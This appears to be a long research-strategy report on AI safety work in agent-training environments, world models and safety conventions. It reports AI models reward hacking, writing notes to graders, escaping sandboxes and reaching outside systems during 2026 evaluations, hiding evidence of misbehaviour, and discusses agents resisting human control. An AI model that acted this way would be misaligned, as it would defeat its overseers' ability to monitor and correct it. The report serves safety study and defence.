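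It is also unclear how long such improvements last. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude developed ways to correct several faults in other models' behaviour, but the company did not test whether the gains survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who trains a model to behave well and then trains it for weeks on programming would want to retest its behaviour afterwards.

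### Who builds environments, and in which formats

Open collections of environments are newer than the private ones that laboratories build or buy. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a public platform that August because environments had been fragmented, closed and hard to share. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* now advertises more than 2,500 environments. Contributors publish each one as a Python package, so other people can install it and refer to a particular version.

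OpenEnv, another open project, tries to make environments from different libraries work together. Its common interface has three basic commands, which start a task, take an action and report the current state. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced that a committee would run the project. Its members included Nvidia, Prime Intellect, a group from Meta, and two sellers of training data and environments, Mercor and Fleet AI. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation now also lists Microsoft and RadixArk as members. The project's supporters include the data firms Scale AI, Surge AI and Turing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not listed as members or supporters.

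The leading laboratories may have little reason to adopt a common format. They train their models to work with their own harnesses, so they would benefit less than someone who wants to combine one company's model with another's tools.

No format has become standard yet. HuggingEnvs, a public collection, includes three sample environments, each written separately for six frameworks. In Arthur's terms, OpenEnv also makes an early lead less decisive, because it lets developers use environments from a rival library without rewriting them.

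OpenEnv deliberately leaves rewards to other libraries, so a researcher who wanted every grader to record the model's commands would have to persuade the maintainers of each library that defines graders, not just OpenEnv's committee. She might have more influence over OpenEnv's planned automatic checks, which are supposed to measure an environment's quality and its contribution to a model's learning. If the checks measured learning by how fast the reward rises, they would give the faulty environment in the table above an excellent rating.

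### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's biggest overhaul of its environments came before that summer's security incidents. In February, staff noticed that the model they were training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier saved version.

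By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Every environment must now follow an agreed specification, and staff had to recertify each repaired one before it returned to training. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. The new process makes it harder to accidentally expose chains of thought to graders.

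In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. A wrong setting had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. Anthropic later counted four such incidents, each involving a different model.

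These were evaluations rather than training runs, but Anthropic suspected that faulty training environments had contributed. The evidence is mixed. The experiment with 80 environments shows that reward hacking can produce similar behaviour. But Anthropic found no single cause for one of the main faults, a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. The fault appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment environments reduced it.

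Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a program to detect escape attempts. It also asked outside testers to follow new rules. Sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. Before testing begins, they should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision and confirm that each task can be solved. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If they instead tell the model that it has no access and this is false, the model may conclude that whatever it finds online is part of the exercise.

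For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July incident and to early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring. When the system raises an alert about a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

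In September, one of OpenAI's agents still found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, which is a full argument about the run's risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous for AI.

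The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the practical advice. Developers should use both people and AI agents to review training tasks, and adjust graders to penalise exploits. They should keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and a run should pause automatically before a serious alert leads to harm. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, adds in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to grade or generate data for other models, which would help with defaults that spread through training data.

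The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full list would greatly improve on current practice but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted companies to count an attempted violation as an incident even if their safeguards stopped it. This would matter for training environments, since a blocked exploit still shows what the model has learned to try.

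By November, OpenAI had made one of these restrictions stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. It also describes teams of the company's strongest models looking for weaknesses in its training system by trying to break out of it. All these accounts come from the companies themselves, and most describe the safeguards without showing how well they work.

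### Which defaults are still open

Anthropic and OpenAI have now largely settled how they handle network access, so an outside researcher can add little there. She could still help smaller developers by making a closed sandbox the default in an open library. For tasks that need web pages, developers can supply saved copies, though OpenAI advises testing the store of copies for weaknesses too.

There is still no settled convention in the public collections for testing graders before use. A basic test checks that the correct solution passes and the unchanged program fails, then has a strong model try to pass without doing the task. The last step is important because an exploit that appears in 1 per cent of ordinary attempts would be missing from a sample of 100 more than a third of the time.

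Reviewers also have to act on the warnings. At Anthropic, they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a program flags 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewers get 180 warnings, half of them wrong, and can easily dismiss a correct one. A researcher who halved the false alarms might do more good than one who found a few extra faults.

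*Reporting known flaws.* Each package on Prime Intellect's hub has a version number, so its author could attach a list of known exploits to each version, and training software could refuse versions with serious ones. Companies that sell environments have a reason not to disclose their flaws, so buyers or funders might have to insist on it. Publishing the lists also carries a risk. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that documents that merely discussed Claude's tendency to reward-hack could make a model trained on them do it more or less often. The result is preliminary, but it is a good reason to keep detailed lists of exploits out of training data.

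*Keeping logs and reading them.* Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept records. It eventually scanned about 481 million of them, and a first pass narrowed these to 9.2 million for Claude to review. But it found the incidents late. The office of US Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later found one from January that it had missed until August. Logs may also become less trustworthy. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their recording tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

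A laboratory can keep better logs without waiting for its rivals, and should start before its next large run.

*Held-out tests of honest behaviour.* Prime Intellect points out that an environment and an evaluation of an agent are basically the same thing, since both combine tasks, a harness and scoring rules. A developer can therefore easily train a model on a test, after which a good score may reflect only that training. A held-out test is one that developers agree never to train on.

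The model in the 80-environment experiment behaved well when nothing was scoring it, which suggests that such a test needs a visible grader and a tempting exploit. One design is a task with no legitimate solution, where the right response is to stop and say so. Anthropic has added a security exercise of this kind to its pre-release tests. In one simulation based on its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

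AI developers often need new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered, and staff discovered these failures only by using the model internally. An outside group could write such tests, and keep them private, without access to anyone's training environments.

### Whether to enter here

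Agent-training environments are the least speculative of the new areas a researcher might enter. They already shape the leading models, their open formats are still changing, and she can measure an exploit on a small budget. Much of the work would also be research on current systems, so she would not have to choose between studying those systems and entering a new area.

Her influence on the leading laboratories is much less certain. An Anthropic employee could help change every production environment in a month, while an outsider can't see them. The most promising indirect route is through suppliers such as Mercor and Fleet AI, which help govern OpenEnv. If they adopted a test for graders there, they might also apply it to the environments they sell. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened.

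Companies also have their own reasons to fix graders, since a model that cheats on programming tasks is a worse product. In the earlier illustration, the exploit almost eliminated real repairs. A researcher who corrects that grader makes the model both more honest and better at programming, so the objection that critics made to preference learning applies here too. It applies more strongly to building new environments, which Prime Intellect promotes as a way to make open models more competitive.

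She can avoid much of this problem by checking existing environments instead of building new ones. She should look especially for faults that customers wouldn't notice, such as an exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts but teaches the model to tamper with its own records. Held-out honesty tests and public reports of flaws also have fewer commercial backers than better coding tasks do. Private laboratories are likely to put less effort into these projects on their own, and a small outside team could start on them with public environments.

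## World models

World models are a more speculative field to enter than agent-training environments. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems are still language models, and the companies that hope to replace them have few products. The term "world model" also covers three kinds of system with little in common, and a researcher who confuses them may prepare for the wrong one.

### Three kinds of world model

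Some world models help an agent choose actions by predicting their results. Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains an agent on such predictions. A version published in *Nature* in 2025 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, uses its predictions to compare plans when it acts. It turns each video frame into a shorter, abstract description and predicts the next description rather than the next frame's pixels, because many details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, are impossible to foresee. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could control robot arms without training on the particular task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) specifies that the robot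 handled objects in new surroundings "using planning with given subgoals", so the model did not have to work out the intermediate goals itself.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the main advocate of this approach, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue it. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it was starting from fundamental research and would not have a product in three months. In autumn 2026 its co-founder Michael Rabbat told a conference panel that AMI was still in a research phase, and later said it had no plans to announce products or dates, as Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports. LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika's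 published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), that the field needs a few more conceptual breakthroughs. Planning predictors are useful in robotics research, but they are far from being the leading approach in AI as a whole.

Other world models generate scenes a person or an agent can move around in. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, creates them from a text description. The start-up Odyssey opened a public preview of a similar model, Odyssey-3, in the autumn of 2026. The business site Inc. Russia describes a demonstration in which an agent received a task in ordinary language and carried it out inside a generated scene so that it could learn from the result. The preview only generates scenes, and robotics will need further work.

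Odyssey's published score shows why a buyer should check how realistic such scenes are. The model scored 66.1 on a test of physical behaviour, but the company used a selection method to pick one of eight generated videos for each problem. Without selection, the model averaged 63.4. An agent trained in a scene with faulty physics could learn to exploit the faults, adding to the grader problems that any training environment has.

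Generated scenes are the closest to commercial use. The chipmaker AMD plans to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, a start-up that makes them. Inc. Russia also reports that another start-up, Reactor, offers them for testing robot software. Generated scenes will probably help train and test the leading agents rather than replace them.

The remaining kind is an explicit model, which people or programs write in mathematical form so that a proof can refer to it. Engineers have long used such models for narrow systems like aircraft controls. Nobody has one that covers the situations a general-purpose agent would meet, so this kind is the furthest from becoming the dominant approach.

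### How an agent plans with a predictor

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out the planning process, which engineers call model-predictive control and have used in simpler forms since the 1950s. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A perception module turns the camera image into a description of the current state.
2. The agent proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and continues to the end of the sequence.
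4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The agent tries other sequences and keeps the one with the lowest total.
6. It carries out only the first action or the first few, looks again and makes a new plan.

The world model predicts s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), where s is a state and a is an action. The agent looks for the actions that minimise C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).

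Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a pan of hot soup to a table. It gives each state it predicts a penalty, mostly for time and energy, and the numbers here are invented. Plan A goes the long way round an armchair, and its three predicted states have penalties of 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 5. Plan B cuts through a gap behind the armchair, with penalties of 1, 1 and 0. Its total is 2, so the robot chooses plan B.

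Planning of this kind is slow, so LeCun's agent would also have a faster mode. A second network would learn to copy the planner's choices and then act without planning, as an experienced driver does.

### LeCun's proposal to put guardrails in the cost

In LeCun's design, the cost determines what the agent tries to do and has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage, low battery charge or dangerous heat. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. Both are weighted sums of simpler terms, and a module called the configurator adjusts the weights to suit the task.

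LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither training nor outsiders can change it and cause a drift towards bad behaviour. Its terms would include safety guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) mentions a cost for violating hard-coded constraints on behaviour. In 2025 remarks reported by Crest Africa, LeCun gave "don't run people over" as an example of a simple guardrail and named submission to humans and empathy as essential ones. In a talk transcribed in the blog post *AMI not AGI?*, he claims more broadly that such systems would be safe by design, whereas developers have to fine-tune language models to make them safe.

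A separate cost term is attractive because it would stay the same while the rest of the agent learned, and an engineer could read it. A language model's good behaviour is spread across its weights, where it is hard to inspect and further training can weaken it.

Several details of the design weaken this protection. The configurator can still adjust the weight of an immutable term. If it sets the weight to 0.01, a guardrail that adds 100 points to the cost for burning someone adds only 1. LeCun saw this problem and suggested keeping the adjustment of the intrinsic cost simple so that the guardrails stay under control. The fast mode is harder to protect because it chooses actions without using the world model or the cost, so a guardrail works in that mode only as well as the second network has copied it.

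The intrinsic cost also takes the perception module's abstract description as input. If that module keeps learning, a pattern that once meant "hand near the hotplate" may come to mean something else, and the unchanged guardrail will then measure the wrong thing. Freezing the perception module would prevent this, but the agent could no longer learn to recognize anything new.

### Byrnes's objection

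In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the larger problem is deciding what to write in the intrinsic cost. LeCun describes its contents in a few phrases, and Byrnes argues that an agent built from them would probably resist human control.

LeCun's examples of intrinsic costs include hunger, pain and a drive towards new experiences. A robot built to avoid an empty battery has a reason to prevent people from refusing to recharge it. One built to seek new experiences has a reason to stop people from limiting what it can do. Removing these drives would not be enough, because an agent with an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also benefits from gaining resources and staying switched on. Curiosity may also be necessary for learning.

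LeCun hopes that other terms in the intrinsic cost will make the agent kind, for example by lowering the cost when nearby people are happy. Byrnes had to guess how a programmer would do this. In his version, people label video frames according to whether anyone in them is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the labels, and the programmer then freezes the network and adds it to the intrinsic cost. An agent could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people into beds and giving them drugs that made them grateful.

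Byrnes identifies two places where the agent must generalize beyond its training. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any people labelled, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases, the agent's search makes errors more likely to matter. If an odd texture in a video produces a very high happiness score, an agent searching for low-cost outcomes may discover it and start making such videos.

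Byrnes thinks the part of the agent that would shape its attitude to humans needs more detail than the rest, even though LeCun wrote a position paper in which every part is equally sketchy. If someone proposed to create a new intelligent species and left its attitude to humans for later, he argues, people would want that settled before any other work began. He agrees that a solution may exist, since most human brains produce some kindness, but nobody knows how they do it.

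His objection is strongest for an agent with wide freedom to act and weaker in a factory, where the cost can be a temperature limit that a sensor measures directly. AMI Labs lists industrial process control first among its intended applications, and promises that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails". Early customers may therefore be satisfied with guardrails that work only because the setting is simple. If developers then used the same design in household robots or general assistants, they would repeat what happened with the light-water reactor, which suited the submarine it was built for and then became the default for power plants on land.

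A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections.

### When the model does not predict the harm

A well-chosen cost function can still fail if the world model is wrong. Suppose a child is sitting behind the armchair in the kitchen, out of the camera's view. The robot learned from videos of empty floors, so it predicts no harm from plan B. An engineer adds a guardrail that increases each plan's cost by its predicted harm times a weight w. Plan B's cost is 2 + w × 0, which is still 2, so the robot chooses it whether w is 10 or 10 million. A strict rule to reject every plan with predicted harm would also allow plan B.

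LeCun's paper contains a possible repair, which is to choose plans by both their average predicted cost and how much the predictions vary. Suppose the model also reports how uncertain it is about each total:

| | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, round the armchair | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Plan B, behind the armchair | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The robot now chooses plan A and avoids the child without having predicted that she was there. If the engineer multiplied the uncertainty by less than about 0.86, the robot would go back to plan B.

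The repair fails if the model underestimates its uncertainty. If the reported uncertainty is below 3.5, plan B scores higher again. Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. If all the models learned from empty floors, they will all predict that plan B is safe, and the estimated uncertainty will be close to zero.

Searching through more plans makes this worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 6, and the model's estimates, with uncertainty already included, are typically wrong by about 1 in either direction. The lowest estimate among 10 plans will be about 4.5 on average, and the lowest among 1,000 will be about 2.8.

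A curiosity term can reverse the repair by subtracting uncertainty from a plan's cost instead of adding it. The cost would then be 4.5 for plan A and −2 for plan B. LeCun and Manyika discuss future systems that could predict how reliable their own predictions are, and LeCun suggests that such a system should try an action with an uncertain outcome to learn from it. A robot might need to seek uncertainty in a simulator and avoid it near people, so someone has to make sure that the setting changes before the robot leaves the laboratory.

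Accounting for uncertainty doesn't solve Byrnes's problem either. If the model correctly predicts that the soup will burn the child but the cost function has no term for burns, the robot still chooses plan B, even with no uncertainty about the outcome.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Two groups of safety researchers have tried to design systems around this problem from the start. For them, early entry means building the new paradigm themselves, so they can choose its defaults rather than persuade others to change them.

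In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or only that its probability stays below some limit.

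In the kitchen, the specification could be that the pan never comes within half a metre of a person. The world model would allow for a person anywhere the camera couldn't see, including behind the armchair, and the verifier would check every such position. Plan B would fail because its route passes too close to at least one of them. Plan A would pass if its route stayed far enough from the hidden area. This is stricter than adding up uncertainty, because a large saving in time can't outweigh a possible burn.

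The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has supported the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. The programme has paid for work on mathematical languages for writing such models, and its proposed uses include electricity networks and clinical trials. So far, the programme has not produced a general-purpose agent with a safety proof.

A proof only covers what is in the world model. If the model left out the possibility of a hidden person, the verifier could correctly approve plan B. Someone must also define harm mathematically, which is manageable for the distance to a pan but much harder for deception or political influence. Language models are getting better at writing proofs, so verification may take less work, but this won't show whether the world model is accurate.

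Allowing for every possibility can also make the system useless. In a crowded kitchen, the verifier may be unable to approve any route, so the robot will stand still. Developers would be tempted to remove unlikely possibilities from the model until the robot moved. The approach therefore looks most promising where physical laws limit what can happen and an occasional refusal to act is tolerable, as in an electricity network with a safe fallback.

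### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and colleagues propose a system that would predict without pursuing goals of its own. Their Scientist AI would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people write, including why they might be wrong or lying, rather than to imitate or please them.

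The system would keep many theories and weight each by how well it explained the evidence. In the kitchen, it might give 95 per cent to the theory that the space behind the armchair is empty and 5 per cent to the theory that someone is there. If plan B had a 40 per cent chance of burning a person who was there, the overall risk would be 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. A guardrail that blocked any action with a risk above 1 per cent would stop the robot. A model that relied only on the most likely theory would have put the risk at zero.

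Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding. It has not yet produced a system that competes with the leading models.

Critics can object that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal and have a program carry out the answer. Developers could block such questions, but someone with a copy of the weights might not. Companies also want systems that complete tasks, so a predictor may be commercially attractive only as a guardrail for someone else's agent. In that role, it would add to the cost of every action and would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to find harms the agent had hidden.

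A neural network may also be unable to weigh theories as the design requires. There are far too many possible theories to check, so the network has to approximate, and the approximation could be overconfident where nobody has data. If none of its theories includes a hidden child, its answer will be as wrong as the robot's. Scientist AI still seems the easier of the two designs to try on current systems, because developers can use a partly reliable probability as one warning among several, while a proof about the wrong model may give people false confidence.

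### Defaults that are still open

The objective could be stored in a separate cost function that people can inspect, as LeCun proposes, or spread through a trained network. Developers may already be moving towards the second option. For each use, Odyssey pairs its world model with a specialised controller that turns predictions into commands. One controller learned from about two hours of recordings of the game Grand Theft Auto V and could then play a different game without more training. But a controller trained on recordings need not contain a readable list of objectives. A developer who wanted one would have to build a separate cost function and keep using it after training a faster network to copy the planner.

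Developers have also not settled whether a world model should report its uncertainty. If the software interface returns only the predicted state, the planner can't penalize plans whose outcomes the model is unsure about. Like the pass-or-fail grader, this interface would be easy to change now. Researchers would also need to test the uncertainty estimate. They could train a model on empty rooms, put people in some of the test rooms, and check whether the reported uncertainty rises in those rooms.

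An agent that plans with a world model simulates its plans before it acts, so in principle people can inspect them. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum essay, argues that this would make the agent much easier to interpret, provided that researchers can understand the world model's hidden states. That is a demanding condition, because V-JEPA 2's predictions are lists of numbers, whereas a chain of thought is mostly in words and a generated scene can be watched as video. Another network could turn the predictions into pictures for a human supervisor, but it might add plausible details that were absent from the planner's predictions. A simpler convention would be to record the value of each term in the cost function for every plan, and to save the best few plans that the agent rejected. An inspector could then see, for example, that the agent chose one plan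 over another because it was faster, and that it predicted no harm.

Meta AI explains that the encoder, which produces the abstract descriptions, may drop information that is hard to predict. This raises a safety question because people are hard to predict. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the planner's abilities depend on what the descriptions contain, and the same must be true of any guardrail that uses them. A researcher could show the model 1,000 short videos, half of them with a hand near the robot's gripper, and train a small classifier to identify those videos from the descriptions alone. If the classifier did no better than chance, a guardrail against crushing hands would probably lack the information it needs.

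A developer could adopt any of these conventions without waiting for its rivals, although recording plans and calculating uncertainty would take some extra computing.

### Whether it is too early

Not much safety work addresses the systems that companies are building now. LeCun's proposal has attracted forum essays, including a long critique by a specialist, but they mostly debate a 2022 paper. Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI are more substantial, but their designers are building alternatives and have limited influence over AMI Labs or Odyssey. The two efforts started with combined budgets of about a tenth of AMI's first funding round. A careful newcomer could therefore do work that nobody else is doing.

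Moving a whole team would be premature. AMI has not described its guardrails in any detail, so outsiders can't tell whether it still intends to use the cost module from the 2022 paper. Tools built closely around that paper might not fit anything the company releases. LeCun has also given no definite date for a first model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. It is also uncertain whether the approach will succeed. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, but moving objects with a robot arm is weak evidence that planning predictors will overtake them.

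It makes sense now for one or two people to spend a few months testing whether V-JEPA 2's descriptions keep the information that guardrails need, and whether common ways of estimating uncertainty detect situations missing from the training data. Meta has published the model's weights, so the project would not need AMI's cooperation. AMI plans to release code openly, according to Financial Express. Its first public library would be a good opportunity to propose an uncertainty field and a record of rejected plans. The project would pose less risk of speeding up the technology than work on better planners, although a reliable uncertainty estimate would help any robot company.

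A larger commitment would be reasonable once a planning predictor can complete long tasks without people supplying subgoals, or once several companies start building on the same library. The second sign may matter more for timing, because a shared library can start to set conventions while the robots are still clumsy.

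## How researchers get a safety convention adopted

A researcher who wants world models to report their uncertainty, or graders to record an agent's commands, has to get other people to do it. She has the most control if she builds a tool that others choose to use. If she joins the team that designs the system, she can influence its decisions but rarely makes the final one. She has even less control if she negotiates a joint position with developers, works through funders and buyers, or helps to write standards and laws, but these routes can reach developers who would never have used her tool.

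### Building a tool that others use

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect, free software for testing language models. A tester supplies a set of problems, a procedure for the model to follow and a scorer. By default, Inspect saves a log of each attempt, including the model's messages and its use of tools. People who choose Inspect to avoid writing their own testing software also get the logs, even if they had never thought about auditing.

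In 2025 the Institute and Redwood Research built ControlArena, a set of experiments on containing untrustworthy agents, on top of Inspect. METR had its own testing system, Vivaria, but moved to Inspect for the measurements of AI agents' abilities that it published in January 2026. METR's move is better evidence of adoption than download counts, because METR gave up a working alternative. But these organisations all test models for safety and already wanted good records, so their choice doesn't show that Inspect has changed how companies train models.

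A working tool can also succeed where an official standard fails. *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998) summarises a March 1997 meeting of 24 Internet engineers. Two official standards for secure email, PEM and MOSS, had failed to win acceptance, while a rival, PGP, had become the standard in practice. But the engineers also noted that few people used encryption even when they should, so PGP's success was limited.

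Researchers can build a safety convention into a tool, but the tool has to save its users work, and someone has to maintain it for years. Preference learning spread partly because it gave companies better products. If people install the tool but turn the safety part off, it has failed as a safety measure. For example, a researcher who added command recording to a grading library could check after six months how many of the published environments using the library had left recording on.

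### Joining the team that designs the system

Designers settle some choices among themselves, such as how many times a model should run its layers, and tools built by outsiders won't change those choices. A researcher who wants to influence them has to take part before they are settled.

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, tried a limited version of this. He first spent about three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He then led Socio-Technical Integration Research, a project that sent about ten doctoral students into 20 laboratories to talk with scientists about the wider effects of their work. Each stay usually lasted around twelve weeks.

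The visitor meets regularly with a scientist to discuss a decision she is facing. They write down what prompted it, what she is taking into account, the alternatives and what might follow from each. In an AI laboratory, an engineer might be choosing what a grader should return and thinking only about speed and storage. The visitor asks what someone might later want to know about an attempt, and the engineer adds a record of commands to her list of alternatives.

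Fisher and his colleagues reported that scientists who hosted visitors changed some safety precautions, disposal methods and experimental designs. The evidence is mainly case studies by the visitors themselves. Nobody assigned visitors to laboratories at random, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Laboratories that accept a visitor are also probably more open to suggestions than most.

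The anthropologist Paul Rabinow had a much worse experience at Synberc, a US research centre for synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms). The centre opened in 2006 with National Science Foundation funding, and Rabinow helped lead its programme on ethics, security and social consequences. He wanted biologists and social scientists to shape the research together from the start. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), he and Gaymon Bennett describe biologists who showed little interest in this and expected them to deal with consequences after the scientific decisions were made. Rabinow eventually lost his leadership of the programme.

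This is one side's account, and the biologists might tell it differently. But Rabinow was asking for much more than Fisher's visitors, who helped scientists with decisions they already had to make. He wanted to change who took part in those decisions. He had no power to insist, and a biologist who ignored him could keep publishing. Before joining an AI team, a researcher should therefore find out which decisions she will take part in and whether anyone has to answer her objections. Even if her colleagues are friendly, the arrangement has failed if they consult her only after they have chosen a design.

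Researchers who join builders also lose some independence. A safety researcher at an AI company depends on it for her salary and often for her computing power. She may need permission to publish, and she will find it harder to criticise a launch that her friends have worked on for a year. Even if she is honest, she may come to see the company's constraints as fixed because everyone around her does.

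Fisher's visitors avoided part of this problem because they stayed students at their universities and left after a few months. An AI researcher could similarly keep an outside employer and agree with the company on a right to publish. She would probably see less than an employee, and the company could decline to invite her back. If she does take a job there, she can first write down which findings would lead her to object publicly, and ask whether her contract would allow it. If every expert took such a job, the field would also lose its outside reviewers, such as those who criticised Anthropic's handling of chains of thought.

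### Agreeing on a joint position with the builders

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a largely volunteer body that writes many of the Internet's technical standards. In November 2013, its participants discussed pervasive monitoring, meaning indiscriminate, very large-scale surveillance of Internet traffic. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) set out their joint position six months later. It commits the IETF to treat such monitoring as an attack and to design protocols that make it harder "where possible".

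Farrell and Tschofenig required designers only to have a good answer if someone asked whether monitoring was relevant to their work and how they had considered it, not to add a new section to every document. They also called for early review of a protocol's basic architecture, because revisiting architectural decisions late is "very costly".

A joint position needs builders who already accept that there is a problem. The people who have to follow it helped to write it, so they are less likely to dismiss it as uninformed. The drawback is loose wording, as with the norm on keeping chains of thought readable. The IETF's wording was loose too, but its steering group reviews proposed standards and can refuse to approve them. No comparable body has to approve an AI company's architecture before training starts.

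An agreed position has probably failed if every signatory later finds that other considerations outweighed it. To check, a researcher could ask the signatories after a year to name one decision they would have made differently without it.

### Working through funders, buyers and organisers

An organisation that controls something people want can attach conditions to it. The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, which grew out of a 2003 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does this with student teams who engineer living organisms. As *Meeting report* describes, teams get a kit of standard genetic parts, access to DNA synthesis and a place at a final event in Paris. Moon (2022), in *iGEM 2021*, counted 350 projects and 7,314 participants in that year's competition, so one rule change reaches thousands of young biologists.

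Judges and organisers review each team's materials and planned experiments. According to *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*, a safety committee then examines any concerns, and a commercial partner screens for hazards.

The rules on gene drives show how this works. A gene drive is a genetic change that offspring inherit more often than chance would predict, so it can spread through a wild population. Teams must declare any plan to use one and can be disqualified if they don't. Twice in each competition cycle, every team fills in a safety form and states whether it is doing any of the listed activities that need prior approval.

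*iGEM and Gene Drives* reports that the organisers found many teams either didn't know the rules or didn't follow them. The organisers responded by giving teams several chances to describe their work and checking those descriptions for undeclared risks. If, for example, the form reveals 60 per cent of the relevant projects and reviewers find half of the rest in the descriptions, the two checks together catch 80 per cent. In practice they might catch fewer, because a team that misunderstands the form may also leave the important detail out of its description.

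Nobody has shown how much the programme reduces risk. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* credits iGEM with educating thousands of young scientists about security, but that number is weak evidence of what they later did. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* describes a more careful study, in which 49 recent participants and 18 experts assessed the risks of real past projects in 2021. The study can compare students' judgement with experts', but it included no students from outside iGEM, so it can't isolate what the programme taught them. With so few people, it could also reliably detect only fairly large differences, at least about three quarters of the typical spread between individuals.

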